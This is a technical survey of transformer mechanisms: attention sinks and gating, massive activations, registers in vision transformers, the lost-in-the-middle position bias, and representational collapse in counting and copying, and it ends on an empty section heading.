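An attention head can still produce an output near zero if it puts almost all its attention on a sink token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the head should give only 1% of its attention to 1,000 other tokens with equal scores. If the sink's score is higher than theirs by g, this requires e^g / (e^g + 1,000) = 0.99, so e^g = 99,000 and g is about 11.5. With 100,000 other tokens, g has to be about 16.1.

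The first token is a convenient sink because the causal mask hides later tokens from earlier ones. Every other token can therefore attend to the first one, and the first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

### Heads that switch off

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that a model running on very long texts with only recent tokens in memory broke down once the first tokens were gone. This happens because softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1. If a sink holds 99% of the attention and the program deletes it, the other tokens' weights become 100 times larger.

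Kaul and colleagues later found that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

Individual heads show how attending to a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the output. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and almost nothing when it attends to the marker. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*,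 Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token when the text is a Wikipedia article.

Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer. Its training text followed fixed probabilities for which character comes next, except that every "t", "e" or space was followed by a copy of the character before it. The attention head learned the copying and attended to the opening marker everywhere else. When the researchers switched the head off, the model failed to copy, but its other predictions didn't get worse.

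They also analysed how such a sink grows. Attending to a token with a small value vector is harmless, so training raises the token's score. The more attention the token receives, the more its value vector affects the output, so training shrinks that vector further. In a simplified version of the model, the score grows like ½ ln t with training time t. Training ten times longer adds only about 1.15 to the score, so a large gap in scores takes a long time to develop.

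In the simplified model, the loss is equally low without a sink, because the first token's value can cancel the contributions of the others, so this analysis doesn't show that a sink is necessary. The cancellation works only because the analysis assumes that each character occurs equally often in every text, and a fixed value can't cancel contributions that vary between texts.

### A task that requires a sink

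Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned this intuition into a theorem about a task that imitates the heads in Gemma and Llama. Each token is a vector with three markers and at least two content coordinates. The markers show whether the token is the opening token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The content is random, except that the opening token has none. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the opening one, and at every other position it must output zero.

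The first theorem concerns a single layer with one softmax head. If its largest error is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as one likes, it puts nearly all its attention on the opening token at every position except the trigger. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. The opening token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero. Its value must therefore be close to zero.
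2. Suppose that an ordinary token x receives a substantial share of the attention at some position where the output should be zero. Removing other tokens can only increase this share, so x still has substantial weight in a very short sequence, where nothing can cancel its contribution. The value of x must therefore also be close to zero.
3. If this happens with more than negligible probability, it affects many different tokens. Among them are two, z and z′, that differ clearly in a single content coordinate.
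4. Now place a trigger t after each of them, giving the sequences (opening token, z, t) and (opening token, z′, t). The correct outputs at the trigger differ by (z − z′)/2.
5. The values of the opening token, z and z′ are all close to zero, so both actual outputs are nearly multiples of the trigger's value. Two outputs on the same line can't match two targets whose difference points away from that line. With at least two content coordinates, z and z′ can always be chosen so that it does.

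The head must keep the ordinary tokens' values intact for use at the trigger, so it must attend away from them at every other position.

The result for several layers is weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions other than the trigger, and doesn't identify the layer.

A third theorem shows that softmax is responsible for the sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the number of tokens, so the weights don't have to add up to one. Ran-Milo constructs a single ReLU layer that solves the task exactly without a sink. Its scores are a positive constant at the trigger and zero elsewhere.

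The behavior of trained networks matched the theorems. On sequences of 16 tokens, the single softmax head put almost all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger, with hardly any variation across 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU version solved the task about equally well and gave the first token almost no attention. In a model with four layers of four softmax heads, most but not all heads had sinks.

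The theorem covers one kind of task, although Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to related ones, such as retrieving a marked token. The multi-layer theorem leaves out the parallel heads and residual connections of real transformers, which appear only in the experiments. The result also doesn't apply to architectures that can output zero in another way. Ran-Milo mentions that sinks don't appear in two of these, gated attention and Mamba. Mamba is a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

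The theorem came too late to count as a forecast, because sinks were already well known and Guo and colleagues had found in 2024 that ReLU attention removed them from their one-layer model. But it has a testable implication, which is that a change to the model should remove the need for a sink only if it gives the head another way to switch off.

### Adding an off switch

The smallest such change adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score and value are both zero. Lowering all scores now reduces the total attention that real tokens receive. For example, 1,000 tokens with scores of −11.5 share only 1% of the attention. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a model with 160 million parameters and found only a slight improvement, because the model still depended on its first tokens when processing long texts. Adding a learned token to the start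 of every training text worked much better, but it gives the sink a fixed position and doesn't remove it.

Gated attention is more effective. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. A value near 0 switches the head off, regardless of how it distributes its attention. They compared several versions of this gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

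| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the output, one per coordinate | 4.8 | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, one per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.79 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values | 29.7 | 125 | 5.82 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 36.4 | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the output, never below one half | 45.1 | 892 | 5.90 |

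The last row is the best evidence for the explanation. This gate also depends on the current token, but it can at most halve the output, and the sink remained almost as strong as before. The result for the gate on the values is also consistent with the explanation. That gate depends on the token that supplies the information, not the one that receives it, so it can't switch a head off for one token and leave it on for the next.

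In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a separate group (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar results with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4% when each head had one gate that depended on the token's current state. It fell only to 41.3% when the gates were the same for every token.

Removing normalization also prevented sinks in models of moderate size, up to a billion parameters, in a study by Gu and colleagues that Guo and colleagues cite. Gu and colleagues computed attention weights with a sigmoid, which does not force them to sum to a fixed total.

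### Mixing as a rival explanation

Barbero and colleagues offer another reason for sinks. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. Attention to a sink slows this mixing. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the opening marker.

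The explanation predicts stronger sinks in larger models, as seen in the Llama 3.1 family, and in models trained on longer texts. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on sequences of 128 tokens and became common with longer sequences.

Sun and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. They trained some models to predict only the tokens after position 1,024, where the danger of too much mixing should be greatest. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. Qiu and colleagues' gated models also performed better on long texts than models with sinks. After context extension to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the standard model.

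Sinks are therefore not necessary for processing long texts. The idea that models need to limit mixing can still be right, because a gate also limits it. The two explanations overlap, since a head that is switched off mixes nothing.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same token, and the two seem to be connected. If a few coordinates are enormous, the normalization before each attention layer shrinks the rest to almost nothing, leaving nearly the same vector whatever the token was. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations had a cosine similarity close to 1 after the step that creates those activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the direction of such a vector stays stable in later layers. A constant vector gives a constant key, which makes it easy for a head to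 learn queries that match it.

The order in which massive activations and sinks appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. But the paper also held the massive coordinates at ordinary values and concluded that whether they cause the sink depends on the architecture.

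Sun and colleagues tested the connection by training models that differed in one respect at a time.

| Change | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0 | 92 | 10.0 |
| Normalization replaced by a tanh-like function | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
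| No weight decay | 33.8 | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Training only on positions after 1,024 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1 | 291 | 11.3 |

The first three changes made the largest activation between 7 and 41 times smaller but left the sinks in place. Training only on late positions produced far fewer sinks but made activations ten times larger. Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values also affected the two unequally, reducing the largest activation by 88% but attention to the first token by only 36%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena occur together because of the usual design of transformers, not because either requires the other.

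This is stronger evidence than Kaul and colleagues had for the same conclusion, because it includes changes in both directions. It also fits the theorem, which shows that a softmax head may need a sink but doesn't specify how the model marks it. Massive activations are one way to make the first token recognizable, and the model without ordinary normalization evidently uses another.

A head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from all the others, so head size matters. Smaller heads also weaken the model, as the higher perplexity shows. But when Sun and colleagues kept the total size constant by using 512 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 32 heads of 128, still only 11.0% of heads had a sink. All these models used the same softmax, so softmax alone can't determine how many heads develop a sink.

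### High-norm tokens in images

Vision transformers have no causal mask, so every patch of the image can attend to every other. They usually also have a class token, which collects information for the final answer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reported that maps of the class token's attention often had bright spots in empty parts of the background. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, these spots were patches whose output vectors were about ten times longer than usual. These patches made up 2.4% of the total.

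The long vectors occurred where a patch looked almost the same as its neighbours, as in a clear sky. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of single patches to find out what they contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from normal vectors and only 22.8% of the time from long ones. But they identified the type of aircraft in a picture 17.1% of the time from normal vectors and 79.1% of the time from long ones. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

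To fix this, they added a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and whose outputs the user discards. The long vectors then disappeared from the patches. On one standard dataset, a method that locates objects from DINOv2's internal features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% correct. One register was enough to clean up the maps, although adding more improved classification slightly.

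Registers originally required retraining a model from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this retraining. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently high activations at the long vectors. The method adds an empty token to a trained model, copies the highest activation of each such neuron to that token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appears in the added token. Object localization with DINOv2 improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers, but it barely changed with OpenCLIP.

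The same technique can put a long vector on any chosen patch, which erases the patch's content. An attacker can often make CLIP misclassify an object by writing another object's name on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors onto the writing, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%.

### Do language and image models share a cause?

The mechanisms look much alike in both kinds of model. A few neurons create an extremely long vector for a token, which then usually receives strong attention. Both kinds can also use a dedicated extra token instead of an ordinary one. When Jiang and colleagues removed the long vectors by setting the responsible neurons to zero, without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. Softmax is probably part of the cause in images too. The most direct evidence is earlier work by Bondarenko and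 colleagues, cited by Qiu and colleagues, in which gated attention reduced both concentrated attention and outliers in vision transformers.

The absence of a causal mask can explain why the location differs. No patch has the first token's special position, so the sink has to be selected by content, and losing a patch that duplicates its neighbours loses the least information.

Softmax normalization doesn't explain why high-norm tokens store information. A sink in a language model works because its value vector is close to zero, whereas the high-norm tokens in DINOv2 carry information about the whole image. Some of Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that storage is not the main function of these tokens. When they spread the neurons' activity over five added tokens instead of one, the other tokens received almost the same contribution from them (cosine similarity 0.985). The added tokens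 therefore seem to supply a nearly fixed contribution, whatever else they contain. But additional trained registers improve classification slightly, which suggests that models can also use them for storage.

Training also affects whether high-norm patches appear. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, uses softmax but has no such patches. In DINOv2, they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them. Comparisons between models also depend on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so it finds some in every model, even those with no separate group of long vectors.

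A direct test would be to train DINOv2 with and without a gate on each head and repeat Darcet and colleagues' measurements. If the long vectors exist only because heads need a way to switch off, adding the gate should remove them. If the model also needs somewhere to store information about the whole image, some background patches' vectors should still predict the aircraft better than the patch's own position, even if those vectors are no longer unusually long.

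## Position bias in causal transformers: the neglected middle

Language models often make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long text than in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that this pattern exists before training and comes from the causal mask and the residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's residual stream. The argument can be used to predict how strongly each token influences an untrained network's output, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether a trained model will find a fact in the middle of a text.

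### How the causal mask creates an order

Attention compares tokens by their content. Without a causal mask or another position signal, reordering the input tokens only reorders the output vectors. Such a layer is permutation-equivariant, like a graph network, and treats a text as an unordered set.

The causal mask breaks this symmetry. The first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. Since each position can attend to a different number of tokens, any reordering of the positions changes the mask.

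For the last token, the effect takes two layers to appear. Suppose each token holds one number and attention averages all the numbers a token can see. The inputs 6, 0, 0 and 0, 6, 0 contain the same numbers and end in the same token. One layer turns them into 6, 3, 2 and 0, 3, 2, so the last token holds 2 in both cases. After a second layer, it holds 11/3 in the first case and 5/3 in the second. The 6 counts for more in first position because all three tokens include it in their averages after one layer, compared with only two when it is in second position.

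Most language models also have explicit position signals. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from each score. Chowdhury's derivation includes neither RoPE nor ALiBi.

### The averaging matrix

In an untrained network, queries and keys are random. Their scores are close to zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly, and token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. These weights form the averaging matrix M, with Mᵢⱼ = 1/i if j ≤ i and 0 otherwise.

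To include residual connections, Chowdhury uses

N = (1 − a)I + aM,

where I leaves every token unchanged and a is the share that comes from attention. After H layers, the influence of token j on the last token is the entry in the last row and column j of Nᴴ. These entries add up to 1. The model leaves out normalization and the feed-forward layers, because they process each token separately and move no information between positions.

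Four tokens and two layers are enough to show the result. Without residual connections, the last token averages four vectors, each of which is already an average. The first token contributes to all four, so its influence is

¼(1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 25/48.

The second token contributes to only three of them and gets ¼(½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 13/48. The third and fourth get 7/48 and 3/48.

With a = ½, the matrix for two layers is

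N² = ¼I + ½M + ¼M².

The three terms correspond to paths that use attention in neither layer, one layer or both. For the first token, they add up to an influence of 0 + ½ · ¼ + ¼ · 25/48 = 49/192. For the last token, the first term is ¼ instead of 0, and the total influence is 75/192.

| Two layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | 25/48 (52%) | 13/48 (27%) | 7/48 (15%) | 3/48 (6%) |
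| Residual connections, a = ½ | 49/192 (26%) | 37/192 (19%) | 31/192 (16%) | 75/192 (39%) |

The second row has the U shape. Its lowest point is the next-to-last token, and this remains true for longer texts.

For a long text, let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length. Without residual connections, the influence per unit of length is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

For a single layer, this equals 1 everywhere. For more layers, it grows without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end. With residual connections, the influence has two parts. The last token gets a separate spike of weight (1 − a)ᴴ, and the rest follows the curve

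Σᵣ C(H, r) aʳ (1 − a)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

Here r, which runs from 1 to H, is the number of layers in which a path uses attention, and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose those layers.

Chowdhury describes the middle of the text as a "dead zone" of order 1/(H − 1)!, but this estimate applies only to the model without residual connections. With 24 layers, that model gives an influence of about 10⁻²⁶ per unit of length halfway through the text, compared with 1 if influence were spread evenly. With residual connections and a = ½, the value is about 10⁻⁴, which is still low but 22 orders of magnitude higher.

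### Tests before and after training

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, using random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The test measured each token's influence by a gradient, which is how much the final output changes when the token's starting vector changes slightly. The measured curve was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the curve the theory predicts.

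Removing RoPE barely changed the curve, again with a rank correlation of 0.99. Random Gaussian queries and keys have a rotational symmetry, so RoPE's rotations don't change the distribution of their scores. Two sizes of GPT-2, which encodes position by adding a vector to each token, had the same U shape before training.

The rank correlation is weak evidence for the spike at the end, because the spike is only one of 2,048 positions. A measured curve with no spike could still reach 0.997. Chowdhury's plots are better evidence because the spike is visible in them.

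The pretrained Qwen2-0.5B's curve, averaged over 200 texts, was also U-shaped. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with about 100 before training. Training also spread the peak at the end over the last 10% to 15% of the text, whereas the formula allows a peak of only one token. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model had sharp peaks at the boundaries between them, but the untrained model did not.

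Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the architectural bias. In another experiment, the middle fell further behind the end during 100 training steps on 50 documents, but such a short run is weak evidence about full training.

### How large is the spike?

Chowdhury treats the spike as a large, constant feature of deep networks. This follows from the formula only if a is small. For a = ½ and 24 layers, the spike's weight is 0.5²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. The average weight in a text of 2,048 tokens is about 1 in 2,000, so the last token would have far less influence than average. It would have about 85 times as much influence as the token just before it, but only about as much as a token halfway through the text.

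The last token keeps a substantial share only if a shrinks as the network gets deeper. If a = 1/H, the spike's weight is (1 − 1/H)ᴴ, which is 0.36 for 24 layers and approaches 0.37 for very deep networks. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, use a scaling of this kind, in which each layer makes a smaller change in deeper networks. They find that the causal mask can favour early tokens and residual connections can preserve an advantage for late ones, but that neither forces a U shape on its own.

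Settling the question would take little compute, because it requires no training. One could measure the last token's share of influence in untrained networks with 12, 24 and 48 layers. The share should fall by the same factor with every added layer if the design of a layer fixes a, but it should hardly change if a is close to 1/H.

### Mixing values from trained models

An earlier theory predicted a bias towards the start only. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with attention but no residual connections, the share of influence on every token that comes from the first token approaches 100% as layers are added. Softmax never gives a visible token zero weight, so each layer passes some influence back to the first token. The first token attends only to itself, so that influence never leaves it. This effect builds up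 over many layers, whereas an attention sink forms within a single head. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections and lets the share of attention differ between layers. It proves that, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, all influence ends up on the first token if the layers' attention shares add up to infinity. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Any constant share gives an infinite sum, so Chowdhury's model with a fixed a also converges on the first token.

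They then compared predicted and measured influence in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, each on three text collections. Their error measure is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 when the prediction used attention alone, 0.60 when it gave attention and the residual connection equal shares, and 0.09 when it used the shares measured in each layer.

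This calculation uses shares measured in trained models, so it is not a forecast from the architecture alone. It comes closest to being one for the five ALiBi models, where its only other inputs are the mask and the fixed distance penalties. For the RoPE models, it also uses attention patterns measured on real text. The main comparison used texts of only 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, equal shares did almost as well as measured ones for two of the smaller ALiBi models, with errors of 0.15 against 0.14 for BLOOM and 0.18 against 0.16 for MPT.

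Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the prediction that weaker attention moves influence from the start of the text to the end, and that stronger attention does the reverse. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to rule out chance. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because altering one layer also alters the attention patterns of later ones.

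Their theory doesn't guarantee a U shape either. They give a three-token example that meets their conditions for the causal mask and residual connections, yet the middle token has 84% of the influence.

Influence also differs from retrieval accuracy. These studies measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token, averaged over many texts. A token can have little influence on average and still receive strong attention when a question makes it relevant. Chowdhury does not claim that the gradient measures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work.

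### Lost in the middle, 2023 to 2025

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence on accuracy. They gave language models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the passage was in the middle. At its lowest, it was below the 56.1% the model scored when answering from memory, without any passages.

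Two of their results suggest that the causal mask plays a part. First, encoder-decoder models, which read the input without a causal mask, depended less on position, but only for input lengths they had seen in training. Longer inputs produced a U shape in these models too. Second, models became almost perfect at looking up a value in a list of random keys when the researchers put the question at the start as well as the end. When the question appears only at the end, the mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it. Repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, however.

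Later tests found other shapes. In *HELMET* (2024), models given texts of up to 128,000 tokens generally did best with the most recent information. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start, which is the opposite of what the averaging matrix predicts.

### How much current models neglect the middle

By 2026, the effect was small or absent for some models in simple retrieval. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from every depth of the text. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% for facts at the midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U shape, and its accuracy on questions requiring logical inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

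*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the 20-document experiment in four languages, with 500 questions per language. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
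| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still did slightly better at the beginning and end. The gaps are far smaller than the 20 points found in 2023, but part of the improvement may come from an easier test. In 2023, the other passages were those a search system had ranked most relevant to the question, while Li and colleagues chose theirs at random. They also tested multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first and didn't rise again when it came last. The shape of a model's position bias can therefore depend on the task.

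A harder test produced much larger drops. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. They filled the rest with ordinary prose, other problems with worked solutions, or other problems without answers. The table shows the percentage of problems that eight of their nine models solved, with each newer model listed below an older one from the same company.

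| Model | Solved filler, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unanswered filler, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

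Three of the four newer models had almost no difficulty with solved filler. Unanswered filler lowered accuracy in all four by 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the text. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little.

When the filler was ordinary prose, three of the five older models were within four points as accurate with the target problem in the middle as with it at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. A middle position is therefore not enough to make these models fail, and the surrounding text also has to compete with the problem. When the target was in the middle, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. If the filler problems are unanswered, a model may also fail to identify which problem to solve, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their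 data can't fully separate this from an effect of position.

In practical search systems, the order of the documents may matter less than these experiments suggest. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found the effect marginal in such systems. Real search results contain misleading passages as well as useful ones, and a favorable position increases the influence of either.

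### Remedies

Different training data can remove much of the bias without changing the architecture. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that the bias arises because ordinary training doesn't teach models that important information can be anywhere in a text. It reports that Mistral-7B largely overcame the problem after training on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In *LongCrafter* (2026), models trained on another synthetic dataset found the right document among 20 with almost perfect accuracy at all five positions tested. Versions trained on two rival datasets became less accurate as the document moved later, falling to about 71% in one case and 40% in another. These results count against Chowdhury's view that the architecture makes the middle especially hard to use, at least once training targets the problem.

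Letting a model reason at length before answering also helps. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek models in reasoning mode were less sensitive to a document's position. But three of the four newer models in the mathematics test had reasoning on and still lost accuracy with unanswered filler.

A user can also repeat the important part at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models came within four points of their normal accuracy when Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the problem there. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested this way were still 10 and 12 points below normal.

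Changing the attention mechanism removed the dip in the middle in a small model. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, note that a token's content reaches later tokens both directly and through the tokens in between. Their method reduces the direct attention to an earlier token if it resembles the token just before the current one, on the assumption that its content has already arrived indirectly. They trained two models with 450 million parameters and tested them on finding a five-digit number hidden in a text. The standard model was less accurate when the number was in the middle than when it was near either end. The modified model had no such dip and was more accurate at every position. The texts were 1,216 tokens long, compared with 1,024 in training, so the result may partly reflect better handling of unfamiliar lengths.

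The modified model keeps the causal mask and the residual connections, so these components don't make failure in the middle inevitable. The change adds no parameters but reduces training speed by 31% and the finished model's speed by 10%.

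## Counting and copying in transformers: inputs that become indistinguishable

A language model predicts the next token from a single vector, the last token's residual stream after the final layer. If two inputs produce almost the same vector, the model must respond to both the same way, even when the correct answers differ. Attention makes this more likely for long inputs because it computes weighted averages, and one token has little effect on the average of many.

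### What an average loses

Suppose a text consists of n ones and a zero, and a head attends to all of them equally. The average is n/(n + 1). One more 1 changes it by

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

Many language models use bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart. Adding another 1 to a sequence of n ones and one zero changes its average by 1/240 for n = 14 and by 1/272 for n = 15, so from 15 ones onwards, the averages for neighbouring counts differ by less than one step of the format. The first two counts to share a value are 18 and 19, whose averages both round to 243/256. From n = 511, the average rounds to exactly 1, the same value as for a sequence with no zero.

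Real models are less limited than this example. Their vectors have thousands of coordinates, their heads can attend to some tokens more than others, and later layers can enlarge a small difference unless rounding has erased it.

Higher precision doesn't always help. Without a causal mask or a position signal, attention preserves only the proportions of the tokens. The inputs 10 and 1100 both average to ½, and they remain indistinguishable in every layer because all the ones get the same vector and so do all the zeros. This happens because softmax weights sum to one. A plain sum would give 1 for the first input and 2 for the second.

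### The collapse theorem

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, extended the argument to models with a causal mask and position signals. They compare a text with a copy in which the last token appears once more. If the position signal fades to zero with distance, the final vectors of the two last tokens become arbitrarily close as the text grows. They call this representational collapse. The proof has four steps:

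1. Attention scores are bounded, so each token's share of attention approaches zero as the text grows. The extra token therefore takes almost nothing from the others.
2. The position signals of distant tokens barely differ between the two texts, so the other tokens' shares hardly change.
3. Each head therefore produces nearly the same output for both texts. The residual connection adds the last token's own vector, which is also the same because the last token is the same.
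4. The next layer starts from nearly equal vectors, and the argument repeats.

With limited precision, the two vectors eventually become identical, and the model must then miscount at least one of the texts.

The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens, and that length may be very large. As with attention sinks, a modest score advantage can let one token keep nearly all the attention even in a very long text. Barbero and colleagues also acknowledge that RoPE, which most leading models use, fades with distance only under specific conditions. They rely on experiments for RoPE, including one in which collapse occurred in an untrained layer with each of four position schemes.

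Direct measurements in Gemma 7B show this collapse. When the model was asked to count a row of ones, the final vectors for neighbouring counts were almost as close as the number format allows once the row reached about 50 digits. Using random digits instead of ones delayed the collapse. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading model in 2024, but examined only its answers, not its internals. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" incorrectly at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, which fits the causal mask's bias toward early tokens. When it had to count, its errors grew quickly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100. Barbero and colleagues infer from this that the model was estimating rather than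 counting.

These answers are weaker evidence for collapse than the measurements in Gemma. The theorem requires a repeated last token, so it doesn't cover the row that ends in a zero. The answers also improved considerably when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a 1, so the model could still detect the zero with that hint.

### When rounding makes two inputs identical

Rounding can make the collapse exact. If a computer adds ones in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the sums inside softmax. When a text ends in a long run of one token, these sums eventually stop changing, so further copies of the token get identical vectors. The next layer's sums then stop changing too. Beyond some length, another repetition has no effect on the next-token prediction,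 however wide the model is.

The theorem predicts an error when a model has to copy a long run of the same letter and then stop. If the model writes the last letter correctly, its next prediction is the same as the previous one, so it writes the letter again and never stops. Guo and colleagues saw similar errors in leading language models, which copied random strings almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few letters when the string contained long runs.

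The theorem probably doesn't explain those errors, though. It covers models without a position signal and some versions of ALiBi, but not RoPE. Its guarantee also requires very long inputs, about 32 × 2¹⁶ (2.1 million) tokens for a model with 32 layers, 16-bit numbers and no position signal. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, small models with RoPE failed on rows of identical letters no longer than those in training, so these failures need another explanation.

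### Do pretrained models keep the limits of small ones?

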